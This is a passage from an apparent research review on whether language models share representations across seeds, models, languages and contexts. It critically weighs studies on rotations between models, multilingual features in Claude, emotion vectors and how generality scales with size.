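Jha and colleagues describe their result as support for a "strong" Platonic Representation Hypothesis. This version is stronger than the original because it holds that one can find the translation without paired data, but weaker because it covers only models with the same objective and kind of input.

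### Do random seeds produce random rotations?

Models may differ mainly by a rotation, and McCann (2026) claims in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* that this rotation is effectively random, with every orientation equally likely. The study compared nine copies of Pythia-70M with different random seeds, along with very small transformers trained to match brackets.

McCann trained a sparse autoencoder on one copy of Pythia, applied it to the others, and measured explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always outputting the average. From the third of the model's six layers onwards, the mean score was negative, so the autoencoder did worse than always outputting the average. Applying a fitted rotation raised the scores to between 0.85 and 0.99.

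The rotations looked random. The distance between R and the identity matrix (the square root of the summed squared differences between their entries) averaged 31.99 in Pythia. Random rotations in 512 dimensions give about 32. The angles through which R turns different planes also followed the distribution expected by chance.

A rotation can pass both of these tests without being random. Shifting every activation one place along the list of neurons is completely orderly, yet it also gives exactly 32 and spreads the angles evenly. McCann separately ruled out a simple reordering of neurons, but other structured rotations might also pass. In the forum post *Features of SAEs are universal* (2026), McCann asks for the most scrutiny of the claim that the rotation is random, and says the rotation account would be refuted by a pair of models with over ten billion parameters for which rotating does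 not improve reconstruction. That result would count against rotation in general, but it would not test whether the rotation is random.

There is still good reason to expect the orientation of the residual stream to be close to random, because the random starting weights should largely determine it, as in the toy model of superposition. Two models' representations could still match in every other respect. In *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, Ziyin and Chuang show that this happens for a class of deep linear networks. Two such networks, trained by the usual method on different data, learn the same representation up to a rotation in every pair of layers, even though most of the equally good solutions lack this property. Real language models are not linear, so the proof does not cover them.

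For Pythia, the match after rotation was only partial. When McCann ran one copy's autoencoder on another copy's rotated activations, the activity of its latents correlated with their activity in the original copy at an average of 0.25 to 0.44, depending on the layer. Without the rotation, the correlation was below 0.08. The high reconstruction scores are less informative, because random noise with the same average and covariance as real activations scored 0.94 to 0.98 in the bracket-matching networks.

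### What this means for comparing directions

If each seed has its own orientation, comparing raw directions between separately trained models is meaningless. McCann warns that this also affects steering vectors. Three vectors made for one copy of Pythia changed other copies' output 1.8 to 10 times as much as the original's, so a vector can have a large effect that isn't the intended one. In a forum post, McCann recommends rotating steering vectors before using them in another model, but lists the benefit as an untested prediction.

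McCann also argues that studies of universality have relied on comparing raw decoder directions. This criticism does not apply to the main studies of matched latents. Wang and colleagues and Lan and colleagues both paired latents by their activity, and Lan and colleagues then used scores that are unaffected by rotation. Paulo and Belrose did compare raw directions, but within a single model, where there is no rotation between the spaces being compared.

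One of McCann's own findings is hard to reconcile with random rotation. In most layers, at least 99 percent of the raw decoder directions in one copy's autoencoder had a cosine above 0.5 with a direction in another copy's, and the average best cosine was over 0.9. Among 4,096 unrelated directions in 512 dimensions, the best match would typically have a cosine of only about 0.16. McCann interprets the result to mean that the decoder directions match while the encoders read from a rotated space. But a decoder has to rebuild its own model's activations, so if those are rotated, its directions should be too.

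The autoencoders may agree because they started with the same random weights and changed little during training, which used at most about 65,000 tokens. If so, their agreement is not evidence about Pythia's features. A very high raw cosine between separately trained models is therefore a reason to check how the autoencoders were initialised.

### Whether "Plato's Key" validates the Platonic hypothesis

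Two days after Cheng and colleagues published their results, Trask (2026) drew much broader conclusions in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis has been Validated*. Trask writes that neural networks "are converging on the same neurons" and that AI companies are spending billions to make copies of almost the same AI. Trask also suggests that 99.99 percent of training may rediscover what earlier models already contain. If so, training could become far cheaper, capabilities would level off once there were no new concepts to learn, and the worst fears about self-improving AI would be exaggerated. Trask introduces several of these implications with "if true".

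The experiment does not show that the neurons are the same. If they were, reordering them would be enough to align the models, whereas a rotation generally mixes each neuron with many others. Gurnee and colleagues found counterparts for only about 1 to 4 percent of neurons, even between copies of the same model.

The experiment doesn't support the 99.99 percent figure either. Cheng and colleagues kept only facts that both models could recall, which removes most of the differences Trask's argument is about. To estimate how much a new model could reuse from an old one, we would need to measure how often they differ in what they can recall and whether the information they don't share transfers as well.

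Trask's proposal to save money by transplanting neurons also requires moving the weights that produce and use activations. In "Plato's Key", the recipient looked up Paris with its own weights. McCann's results with small bracket-matching networks suggest that moving weights may be harder than moving activations. The networks behaved almost identically, but no alignment brought their weights close to the agreement McCann had specified in advance. The effects of removing a component from one network correlated at only 0.52 to 0.69 with the effects of removing its counterpart from another.

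The predicted plateau in capabilities does not follow from convergence alone. Models that learn from similar text may find the same concepts because that text contains them, which is weak evidence about how many concepts remain to be found elsewhere. Trask's argument that stable representations would help interpretability is stronger. If a rotation maps a concept from one model to another, researchers may be able to reuse some of what they learn about the first model.

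Cheng and colleagues tested one part of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, and their result is good evidence that language models represent the subjects of facts in compatible ways. But the hypothesis also says that models trained on different kinds of input agree, that agreement grows with capability, and that models agree because they represent the same reality. All 12 models in the study were language models, and it did not test whether transfer worked better between more capable models. The evidence that agreement grows with capability remains disputed, since *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* found that most of the apparent global convergence disappeared after calibration.

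There is separate evidence that a rotation can connect images and text. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* studies joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which learn by predicting representations. It proves that JEPAs trained separately on different modalities learn the same representation up to a single rotation if each training pair consists of two observations of the same scene. For other kinds of pairs, the theorem only limits how misaligned the representations can be. In one demonstration, a single rotation between separately trained encoders was enough to produce an image captioner. The paper also finds that next-token prediction needs 42 times as many training samples as the paper's own method to reach such agreement when both train on the same text. Language models can therefore be compatible with one another, as in "Plato's Key",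 while agreeing much less with models of images.

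## Features that serve many languages and contexts in one model

Researchers can study generality, unlike universality, in a single network. They give it inputs that differ in language or format but not in meaning, and check whether the same features are active. They can then change those features and see whether the output changes as predicted in every language or format.

### Early examples from Claude 3 Sonnet

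Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. One of the roughly 34 million latents in the largest autoencoder responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When the model read the first sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese or Greek, this latent had the highest average activation of any latent. It also responded to images of the bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text.

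Other latents responded to both concrete examples of a thing and abstract discussion of it, such as insecure code and discussions of security vulnerabilities. A latent for errors in code was active at a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme, and at a division by zero. It did not respond to the same misspelling in an English sentence, so it was not a general typo detector.

When the researchers set this latent to three times its maximum activation, the model produced an error message for correct code. When they set it to a large negative value, the model predicted what faulty code would have printed without the fault.

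Templeton and colleagues chose examples that were easy to interpret, so these latents do not show how broad a typical latent is. They also found it easier to check that the concept was present when a latent was strongly active than to check that the latent was active whenever the concept was present. They suspect that many other latents represent other kinds of coding error. A latent can therefore work across several languages and still cover only part of a concept.

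### The opposite of "small"

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how features work together when Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model, is asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese.

The researchers found the features by training a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. A transcoder predicts the output of the feed-forward neurons from their input, unlike a sparse autoencoder. For each prompt, the researchers then drew an attribution graph, which shows how strongly features drive one another and the answer, and pruned the features that had little influence.

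The three graphs had a similar structure. Features for smallness and for opposites, active in all three languages, led to features for largeness. Other features tracked the language of the prompt and helped select the right word for "large". Lindsey and colleagues tested this account by changing one part of the computation at a time:

| Part changed | Features suppressed | Features added | New answer |
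|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | Opposites | Synonyms, from an English prompt | A synonym of "small", in the prompt's language |
| Operand | The size meaning of "small" | The heat meaning of "hot", from an English prompt | An opposite of "hot", in the prompt's language |
| Output language | The prompt's language | Another language | The opposite of "small", in the new language |

The first two changes are the best evidence of generality, because features from an English prompt had the right effect in French and Chinese. But the answer changed only when the synonym features reached about four times their activation in the English synonym prompt, and the researchers used six times. The features can therefore change the answer when strongly active, but in ordinary use the model probably relies on other features as well. The threshold was similar in all three languages, which also supports generality,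 because features that belonged mainly to English would probably have needed more strength in French and Chinese.

The circuits were also less alike than the simplified account suggests. Of the 27 features the researchers had grouped as multilingual, 20 were active in all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. So some features were active in every language but had a substantial influence on the answer in only one or two. The count of 10 may be slightly too low because it excludes any feature that fell just below the pruning threshold in one language. The graphs also leave out an important step, because the features for opposites affect those for largeness partly by changing what the model attends to, and the method treats attention as fixed.

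Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published were successful ones. To measure sharing more broadly, they took paragraphs on many topics and translated them into French and Chinese. They counted the features active in both versions of a paragraph and divided by the number active in either, then did the same for unrelated paragraphs. Features near the beginning and end of the model were highly specific to one language, while features in the middle were more often shared by several. Haiku also shared more features across languages than a smaller model.

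Anthropic described these findings to general readers as evidence of "a degree of conceptual universality", although they concern generality within one model.

### Grammar in 23 languages

Size and oppositeness are common concepts with simple words in all three languages. Grammar is a harder test because languages mark it differently. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) studied number, gender, tense and other grammatical properties in 23 languages. They compared Llama-3-8B, trained mainly on English, with Aya-23-8B, designed for those 23 languages.

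For each language and property, the researchers trained a probe on the middle layer to detect, for example, whether a sentence contained a plural. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on the same layer and identified the 32 latents that most influenced each probe. The overlap between languages was as high as 50 percent of the latents on either list, which for two languages means that about 21 of the 32 latents were the same. One latent was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark gender. The results for the two models were mostly similar, so a model does not need a balanced mixture of languages to learn shared grammatical features.

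Removing every latent that was influential in at least two languages reduced the probes' average accuracy in Llama to 61 percent, which is near chance. Two languages is a loose standard for calling a latent multilingual, but removing only the most multilingual quarter of these latents still reduced accuracy to 64 percent. The most widely shared latents therefore accounted for most of the effect.

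The autoencoders may have exaggerated the sharing, because they were trained mostly on English text and could have missed features that occur only in other languages. Brinkmann and colleagues checked that the autoencoders reconstructed other languages well, but Ghosh and colleagues found that autoencoders with quite different latents can reconstruct the same activations about equally well.

Brinkmann and colleagues also changed the latents while a model was translating, because damaging a probe's predictions does not show that the model itself uses those latents. In tests with English, French, German and Turkish, they could alter the tense, number or gender of the output with few effects on other grammatical properties. This is better evidence that the model uses the shared features.

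### English as the default

A shared representation can still favour one language. In Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues found that the multilingual features for largeness acted more directly on the English words "large" and "big" than on their equivalents in other languages. Answers in those languages depended more on additional features, such as one for producing the French word for "large". The researchers describe this as a multilingual representation with English as the default output.

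A model's default language seems to come from its training data. In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) used the logit lens, which converts an earlier layer's activations into word probabilities in the same way a model normally converts its final activations. When Llama-3 processed Chinese text, the English translation of the next word was more likely than the Chinese word itself from layer 17 to about layer 31. The Chinese word became more likely only in the last layers.

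In Baichuan-2, which was trained mainly on Chinese, the pattern was reversed, and English text produced middle-layer activations closer to Chinese words. BLOOM, trained on a more even mixture, had no clear default language. Yet in all these models, the middle-layer activations for an English sentence and its Chinese translation were more similar than those for unrelated sentences, so a model can have a shared representation without a dominant language.

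Wu and colleagues found similar patterns outside ordinary text. When Llama-2 reached a comma in a Python list, its middle layers favoured the English word "and", although the correct continuation was the next item in the list. In LLaVA, which accepts images, the activations for a patch of colour were often closest to the English name of that colour.

These comparisons used existing models that differed in more than their training languages. For *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) instead trained four 12-layer GPT-2-style models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up 20 to 90 percent of the training data, depending on the model. They trained a fifth model on equal amounts of the four non-English languages.

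The researchers scored each feature by how evenly its activity was spread over the languages. They calculated the Shannon entropy of the languages' shares of the text sequences in which the feature was active, then rescaled it to run from 0 to 1. A feature active only in Arabic scores 0, one equally common in two of the five languages scores 0.43, and one equally common in all five scores 1. Bereska and colleagues also used Shannon entropy to measure superposition, but calculated it from different quantities.

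In every 12-layer model, the average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell towards the end. The model trained without English had the same pattern, peaking in layers 5 and 6. This is good evidence that shared features do not depend on English. Harrasse and colleagues call the shared space a fundamental architectural property, but the training data could also explain the pattern, because every model was trained on several languages that describe much the same world.

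A high score does not show that a feature represents a concept, since a comma detector or a polysemantic feature could also score close to 1. The attribution graphs provide better evidence on this question, and they also contained multilingual groups of features in the middle layers. Circuits for determiners, such as "the", were mostly specific to one language.

Four smaller models with four layers each did not show the rise and fall. Harrasse and colleagues suggest that the pattern appears only above a minimum model size. But these models were also trained on simple stories instead of web text, so the difference could come from the training data as well as from size or depth.

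### Swapping feature values between languages

If a feature has the same role in two languages, its activation in one should be usable in the other. Bogdanov and Huang (2026) tested this in five models with between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, in a workshop paper titled *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*. The models solved school mathematics problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. Bogdanov and Huang kept only problems that a model had solved correctly in all six languages.

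They trained a sparse autoencoder on each of several layers, with 128 latents active at a time. To make a swap, they took the activations for the same problem in two languages and found the latents active in both. They replaced these latents' values in one language with their values in the other and left everything else unchanged. They then checked whether this changed the model's most likely next token at the end of its reasoning.

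| Model | Active latents common to two languages | Swaps that changed the next token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 87–96% | 18–63% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11–62% | 17–36% |
| Qwen3-4B | 13–51% | 13–38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4–6% | 9–18% |

The ranges cover different layers. In the fifth model, Phi-3-mini, the languages had 1 to 17 percent of active latents in common.

Gemma had by far the most sharing, yet swaps often changed its output, partly because each swap replaced well over 100 values, compared with about seven in Llama. In a control experiment, values from a different mathematics problem disrupted Gemma's output about as little as values from the same problem in another language. Most of its shared latents may therefore have represented things common to all the texts, such as the format of a worked solution, rather than the content of a particular problem. In most of the other control tests,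 values from the same problem were less disruptive than values from a different one, as expected if the latents carried information about that problem.

The researchers also trained a second set of autoencoders to produce similar latents whenever the problem was the same. These raised CKA between languages at nearly every layer, but swaps became less disruptive, per latent swapped, at only 39 of the 78 layers tested. The disruption fell at all 25 Qwen layers, at none of the 16 Gemma layers, and at 7 of 17 in Llama, where CKA had risen by as much as 0.67. The language models had not changed, so an autoencoder can make two languages look more alike without finding features interchangeable between them.

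A swap can be disruptive even when the languages use the same features. Suppose a feature signals that the answer comes next, and its normal activation is 2 in English and 5 in Chinese. Both languages use it in the same way, but an activation of 2 might be too weak in Chinese. In the Haiku experiments, the features from English prompts also worked only after the researchers made them several times stronger.

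The low figures for Llama may also reflect the autoencoders more than the model. Llama's autoencoders had 12,288 latents but only about 46,000 training activations per layer. The smallest training set that Ghosh and colleagues tested had 5 million, and it gave very unstable latents. Bogdanov and Huang also rescaled the activations for training but not for the main swapping experiment. When they repeated some swaps on the rescaled activations, the conclusion for Qwen held, but results from layers with little sharing depended more on whether the activations were rescaled.

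Brinkmann and colleagues found much more overlap in a different Llama model, but they counted only the latents most relevant to one grammatical property. Bogdanov and Huang counted every latent active at a given point in the text, including those for particular words. The two results are compatible if a model shares some concepts widely and processes much of the remaining text separately in each language.

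### One concept, many questions

A concept may also be useful for many tasks in the same language. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) tested this mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. It used a new method, the Jacobian lens, to find a direction for each token in the model's vocabulary. For example, moving the activations along the direction for "France" makes the model more likely, on average over a thousand texts, to produce that word now or later.

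The researchers replaced one concept with another by measuring the activations along the two concepts' directions and swapping the two values. When they swapped France for China, the model gave China's capital, language or continent, depending on the question. The same replacement therefore worked as input to several computations.

The method was less reliable across a larger set of concepts. The researchers tested countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions for each category. The expected answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Countries worked best and number words worst. Failures were most common where the original concept was only weakly present along its direction, so the model may have represented it in some other way.

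In the study's version of the "small" experiment, the model had to give the opposite of "small" in Chinese, and the directions for the English words "big" and "bigger" were active in its middle layers. Replacing them with the directions for "long" and "longer" changed the answer from the Chinese word for "big" to the Chinese word for "long".

The researchers suggest that the model in some sense "thinks in English". The result could also fit a concept that belongs to no particular language. The method labels each direction with the token it promotes, and Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku's shared features acted most directly on English words, so a shared feature for largeness could appear under an English label.

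Changing a model's internal direction for a concept may affect only some tasks, even if the direction is active in others too. In one test, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced its direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while it read the question. It then named the language as French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to, and it still detected when a French sentence interrupted the text. The "Spanish" direction was active in all four tasks. Results were similar across eight passages.

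The model must therefore have used other information about the language to continue the text. Directions from the Jacobian lens accounted for at most 10 percent of the variance in the model's activations, and they cover only concepts that a single token can name. In an outside commentary collected in Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), Neel Nanda replicated some of the study's findings on an open-weight model.

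### Emotions in different situations and speakers

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for concepts that apply across situations. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions. To get one vector per emotion, they averaged the activations for each emotion and subtracted the average over all emotions.

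These emotion vectors responded to situations that did not name an emotion. The vector for "happy" was active when a user described a daughter's first steps. In another test, a user reported feeling great after taking Tylenol, and only the dose varied. The vector for "terrified" was more active for 8,000 milligrams than for 1,000. The difference appeared mainly in later layers, after the model had combined the number with its context.

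The vectors also affected choices between activities. Adding the vector for "blissful" while the model read about an activity raised that activity's preference score by an average of 212 points, and adding the one for "hostile" lowered it by 303. For comparison, a clearly appealing activity scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583.

These results show that the vectors work in many contexts, but each vector may combine several narrower features. Suppose the model had separate features for sadness about a death, a divorce and a lost job. Averaging over many stories would combine them into one vector, which would respond to all three situations and activate all three features when added to the model. The experiments cannot easily distinguish such a vector from one general feature for sadness.

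The model also appears to represent the same emotion in more than one way. In dialogues, the researchers found one set of directions for the speaker's emotion and another, nearly perpendicular set for the other person's emotion. Both sets applied to users, the AI assistant and characters with generic names, so the representations depended on a participant's role in the conversation rather than on the participant's identity.

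Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a representation of a character's emotion that stays active even when the character is discussing something else. They trained a probe to identify 15 emotions in five kinds of generated dialogue, including some in which the character hid the emotion. On new dialogues of the same kinds, it was right 39 to 83 percent of the time, compared with about 7 percent by chance. But in ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little emotional content. The probe had probably learned patterns specific to the generated dialogues, even though it worked across all five kinds.

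## Whether generality grows with size, training and capability

The claim that larger models have more general features usually combines parameter count, amount of training, and performance. Developers tend to increase all three together, so comparing a small model with a better, larger one can't show which of them matters.

Increasing a model's size alone could make its features more general or less. Small models have fewer dimensions, which favours sharing features between languages, so they might share the most. Consistent with this, Cammarata found broader neurons in smaller image classifiers. But a small model may also be worse at matching a French sentence to a Chinese one with the same meaning.

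### Overlap between translations

The best-known evidence comes from Lindsey and colleagues, who compared translated paragraphs in work published in 2025 on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread. They measured overlap by dividing the number of features active in both versions of a paragraph by the number active in either.

Suppose an English paragraph activates 100 features in one layer, its French translation activates 80, and 60 features are active in both. Then 120 features are active in at least one version, so the overlap is 60/120, or 50 percent. If the English paragraph shares only 30 features with an unrelated French paragraph that also activates 80, the overlap is 30/150, or 20 percent. The unrelated pair is needed as a baseline because some features, such as those for commas, are active in almost any text.

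According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Haiku shared more than twice the proportion of its features between languages that a smaller model did. The difference was especially large between Chinese and either English or French. Features for spelling could produce very little of the overlap between English and Chinese, though they could produce some between English and French, which have many similarly spelled words.

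Anthropic concludes that shared circuitry increases with scale, but it measured this in only two models, which may also differ in training and data. The overlap can also double without the number of shared features doubling. If two paragraphs activate 100 features each and share 50, the overlap is 50 out of 150 distinct features, or 33 percent. If they share 80, it is 80 out of 120, or 67 percent, although the number of shared features has risen by only 60 percent.

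### Longer texts overlap more

Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, returned to this measurement and found that the overlap in features between translations rose with the length of the text. This could be an artefact of the measure, which counts a feature that is active anywhere in a paragraph, however weakly. Longer paragraphs therefore collect more accidental activations, some of which will match. Alternatively, the model may build a fuller representation of the meaning as it processes more text.

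To test this, Jermyn and Gurnee compared only the first sentences of matching English and French paragraphs, then the last sentences. Last sentences are not longer than first ones on average, so accidental activations should produce about the same overlap in both. The last sentences usually overlapped more, whereas for unrelated paragraphs the first sentences did. Both results make sense if the model has represented more of a paragraph's particular content by the end, which makes translations more alike and unrelated texts less alike.

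Jermyn and Gurnee present this as a preliminary experiment. It is good evidence that accidental activations don't fully explain the rise, though they may still contribute to it. It also means that a model's measured generality can change with text length even when its size and training stay the same, so a fair comparison between models needs texts of the same length.

### Other comparisons of size

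Evidence from open-weight models is less clear. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, used a similar measure on 300 sentences, but counted only the features active at the last token. In Gemma-3-27B, English sentences and their Russian paraphrases had an average overlap of 39 percent, compared with 13 percent for unrelated sentences. Karne found the same general pattern at the other two sizes tested, 1 billion and 12 billion parameters, but does not conclude that sharing grows with size.

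Karne also repeated the measurement on Gemma-3-27B with a dictionary 16 times as large, and the overlap fell throughout the network. Each model needs its own dictionary, so some of the difference between two models' scores may come from their dictionaries.

*Qwen-Scope* (2026) looked for the features in Qwen3 models that best indicated toxic text in each language. The overlap between languages was somewhat stronger and more stable in the model with 8 billion parameters than in the one with 1.7 billion. Bogdanov and Huang found that the 1.7-billion and 4-billion Qwen3 models gave similar results. They found much larger differences between model families, although Llama's poorly trained autoencoders probably exaggerate them.

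In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) examined size, training and performance separately. They studied how models choose verb endings, such as Spanish "habla" for "he speaks" and "hablan" for "they speak". Each attention layer contains several heads, which move information between tokens. The researchers copied one head's output from a prompt with "he" into a prompt with "they" and measured how far this restored the ending for "he". They repeated this for every head to map which heads matter in each language. The maps had an average correlation of 0.59 among languages whose verbs change with the subject.

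The size comparison covered 12 models with between 0.5 and 9 billion parameters. Sharing rose with size in some families, but levelled off or changed only modestly in others. Only three families had more than one size, so the comparison could have missed a moderate general trend. Accuracy was also a poor guide to sharing, because languages and models with similar accuracy could differ noticeably in how much they shared. Further training to follow instructions had small and inconsistent effects on sharing.

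The clearest trend was with training. In a 1.7-billion-parameter BLOOM model, the languages' maps tended to become more alike between training steps 1,000 and 300,000. This evidence comes from one model and one grammatical task, and two languages can use the same head without using the same features.

Evidence about universality is similarly mixed. Agreement between vision and language models rose with model strength in some studies, but the number of parameters explained almost none of the variation in the comparison of 162 vision models.

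### When shared concepts appear

*When Meanings Meet* (Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a model first learns separate concepts for each language and merges them later. It uses 26 checkpoints of EuroLLM-1.7B, which are copies of the model saved at different stages of training.

At each checkpoint, the researchers swapped concepts between translation tasks. Suppose the model has to translate the Estonian word for "skirt" into English. They take the model's activations while it translates "mill" between other languages, such as Spanish to Chinese and Polish to Russian, and average them. They then insert the average at the Estonian word, in a middle layer and all later ones. If the model now answers "mill", the activations must represent the concept in a form the model can use to produce English, even though neither English nor Estonian contributed to the average.

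The researchers did this with 256 pairs of nouns. For most language pairs, from early checkpoints onwards, the swap produced the intended word about as often as ordinary translation did, or more often. They also tried activations from a task in which the model copied English words. If English concepts had formed long before shared ones, the activations from copying should have worked much better than the averaged ones at first. They worked only slightly better at early checkpoints when the output was English. When the output was Russian or Chinese, the averaged activations worked at least as well at every checkpoint.

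This is good evidence against a long initial period of separate concepts, but a point early in EuroLLM's training can be late in BLOOM's. EuroLLM was trained on 4 trillion tokens, so the 26 checkpoints are about 150 billion tokens apart on average. BLOOM was trained on far fewer, and its last checkpoint in *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) came after 341 billion tokens. A rise like BLOOM's could therefore be over by EuroLLM's second or third checkpoint.

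Some of the apparent improvement from swapping concepts came from a change in the model's behaviour rather than better concepts. The French word "avocat" can mean either "lawyer" or "avocado". The model normally translated it as "avocado", but after the swap it gave the expected answer, "attorney", because averaging over other languages had removed the ambiguity. The model had also copied the French word "tour" unchanged, and after the swap it answered "tower". An automatic score counts both changes as better translations.

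How well a language connects to the shared concepts seems to depend on how much text in that language the model was trained on. For most of training, English made up half of EuroLLM's data, Chinese 3 to 4 percent and Russian 2 to 3 percent. The swaps improved translation most when the output was English and least when it was Russian. Ordinary translation to and from less common languages improved in the last tenth of training, when the developers added text with parallel versions in several languages. They also greatly increased the share of high-quality text, which may explain some of the improvement.

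Other studies suggest that less common languages benefit less. *Crosscoding Through Time* compared features involved in grammatical agreement at three BLOOM checkpoints. Most of the features that Hindi shared with other languages detected punctuation or brackets, so counting shared features would exaggerate how much grammar the languages had in common.

Karne selected features that were active for both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose automatic labels described a meaning. These features missed the same meaning in Serbian up to four times as often as in an English rewording. Serbian uses both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and the features missed Cyrillic sentences up to 1.35 times as often as the same sentences in Latin letters. Roughly, the less training text a language or script was estimated to have, the more often the features failed. A larger training set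 may therefore do little to make features more general if most of the added text is in English.

### Broad patterns before narrow ones

Within one language, some general patterns appear before specific ones. In *Humans and transformer LMs*, Jian and Manning (2026) followed GPT-2 small through 450 checkpoints as it learned which nouns go with which verbs. For example, we expect a recipient after "gave the book to the" and a place after "walked to the".

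One study averaged GPT-2's next-word predictions for each verb over many sentences and measured how much these averages differed between verbs. The model began to distinguish verbs of giving from verbs of motion about 50 training steps before it began to distinguish verbs within either class. For two other classes, which included "speak with" and "spray with", both distinctions appeared at the same time.

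GPT-2 learns verb classes before the peculiarities of individual verbs, and this order reflects how it learns, not only the statistics of its training text. Because a class has more examples than a single verb, any learner might show the same order, so Jian and Manning built a simple comparison model that only counted which words occurred near each verb. That model picked up the peculiarities of individual verbs first, and the classes became distinct only with more data.

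Even so, GPT-2 learned to handle relative clauses, such as "the person that they spoke with", at different times for different verbs. It did so at around step 950 for verbs like "speak" and around step 1,900 for verbs like "give".

These results concern generality across verbs, while the translation studies concern generality across languages. A pattern can cover many verbs but apply only in English, so training could make a model more specific about individual verbs while its concepts spread to more languages. Jian and Manning also measured predictions, not internal features, and GPT-2 could make similar predictions for verbs of giving without having one feature for all of them.

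### Larger models and abstract subjects

The clearest evidence that generality grows with model size comes from *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026). Xiong treats an attribute, such as "can fly", as a direction in activation space with a threshold, and a concept as the region where activations pass the thresholds for all its attributes. Adding an attribute makes the region smaller, as in going from birds to eagles.

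Xiong tested this on three physical domains (animals, plants and food) and two abstract ones (events and cognition). "Abstract" here describes the subject matter, not how widely the model can apply a concept. In Llama-3.1-8B, fitted directions scored 82.5 out of 100 at recovering the attributes of animals and 71.5 for events. Random directions scored between 45 and 49.

Xiong then compared Llama 3 models ranging from 3 billion to 70 billion parameters. Larger models scored modestly higher on the physical domains and much higher on the abstract ones, though they still scored lower on the abstract domains than on the physical ones. The physical domains had less room for improvement, but Xiong suggests that larger models also use more of their capacity for abstract structure.

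Larger Llama models may also score better on events and mental processes partly because their judgements are closer to those of GPT-4o, which chose the attributes and decided which concepts had them. The attributes of an event or a mental process are more debatable than whether an eagle can fly. Xiong fitted the directions to GPT-4o's labels and did not test whether the models use those directions.

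### Larger models and new facts

Size can also have the opposite effect. People who learn that robins have a certain kind of bone expect sparrows to have it too, but are less sure about whales. *Latent Taxonomies* (Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models learn to make such inferences from text alone.

Sobotka and colleagues invented eight entities with made-up names and arranged them in a hierarchy of pairs within larger groups. Each category had two made-up properties that all its members inherited. The training texts stated which entity had which property but never mentioned the categories. The researchers mixed these texts into the ordinary training data of Pythia and OLMo 2 models for 5,000 steps.

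One entity had an extra property that the texts never attributed to its closest relative. For that relative, a model that had learned the categories should assign this property a higher probability than the extra properties of more distant entities. The researchers measured the difference in log-probability. For example, if the model assigns the first property a probability of 8 percent and a distant entity's property 2 percent, the difference is ln 4, or about 1.39. If the two probabilities are equal, the difference is 0.

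Models learned to generalise along the tree, but the smallest model in each family did so most strongly. The effect generally weakened as models grew from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters in Pythia and from 1 billion to 7 billion in OLMo 2. Larger Pythia models also memorised the stated facts faster.

When Sobotka and colleagues introduced the same facts at later checkpoints of one Pythia model and one OLMo model, the models usually generalised more strongly, whereas adding parameters had the opposite effect. Training on more ordinary text beforehand seems to have helped the models find the structure in the new facts.

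The suggested explanation for the effect of size is that a large model can memorise the facts before there is much pressure on it to learn categories. Eight entities with six inherited properties each make 48 separate facts. A model that represents the categories needs to store only 14 shared properties and each entity's place in the tree. This saves capacity, but a large model has plenty for all 48 facts.

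The faster memorisation supports this account but does not prove it. Each model kept the learning rate of its original training run, so the models may have differed in more than size. The tree was tiny and had no exceptions, unlike most real categories. Both the facts and the generalisation faded within a few hundred steps once the texts stopped.

### Why both results can hold

Xiong tested concepts that appeared in vast amounts of the models' training text, while Sobotka and colleagues tested a few facts that the models had just learned. A model can easily memorise 48 facts, but it can't memorise every sentence about events or mental processes. To predict those sentences well, it has to find general structure, and a larger model can represent more complicated structure. The translation results fit this explanation too, because English, French and Chinese are all common in training data.

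The two studies also measure different abilities. A model can have well-organised concepts for animals and still store a new fact about robins without applying it to sparrows. Increasing a model's size could therefore improve how its familiar concepts are organised while making it less likely to generalise from a small amount of new material.

Developers usually give larger models more data, but Sobotka and colleagues kept the amount of new data fixed. They suggest that larger models may need proportionally more exposure to form categories, and propose testing this by varying size and data together.

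### Missing measurements

No one appears to have published the translation measurement for a frontier model. Anthropic reported its result in March 2025 for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was a small, fast model even then. Karne measured models only up to 27 billion parameters, and Xiong's comparison went up to 70 billion but did not involve translation. If the overlap levels off, or falls once a model has room for separate features in every language, these studies might not show it.

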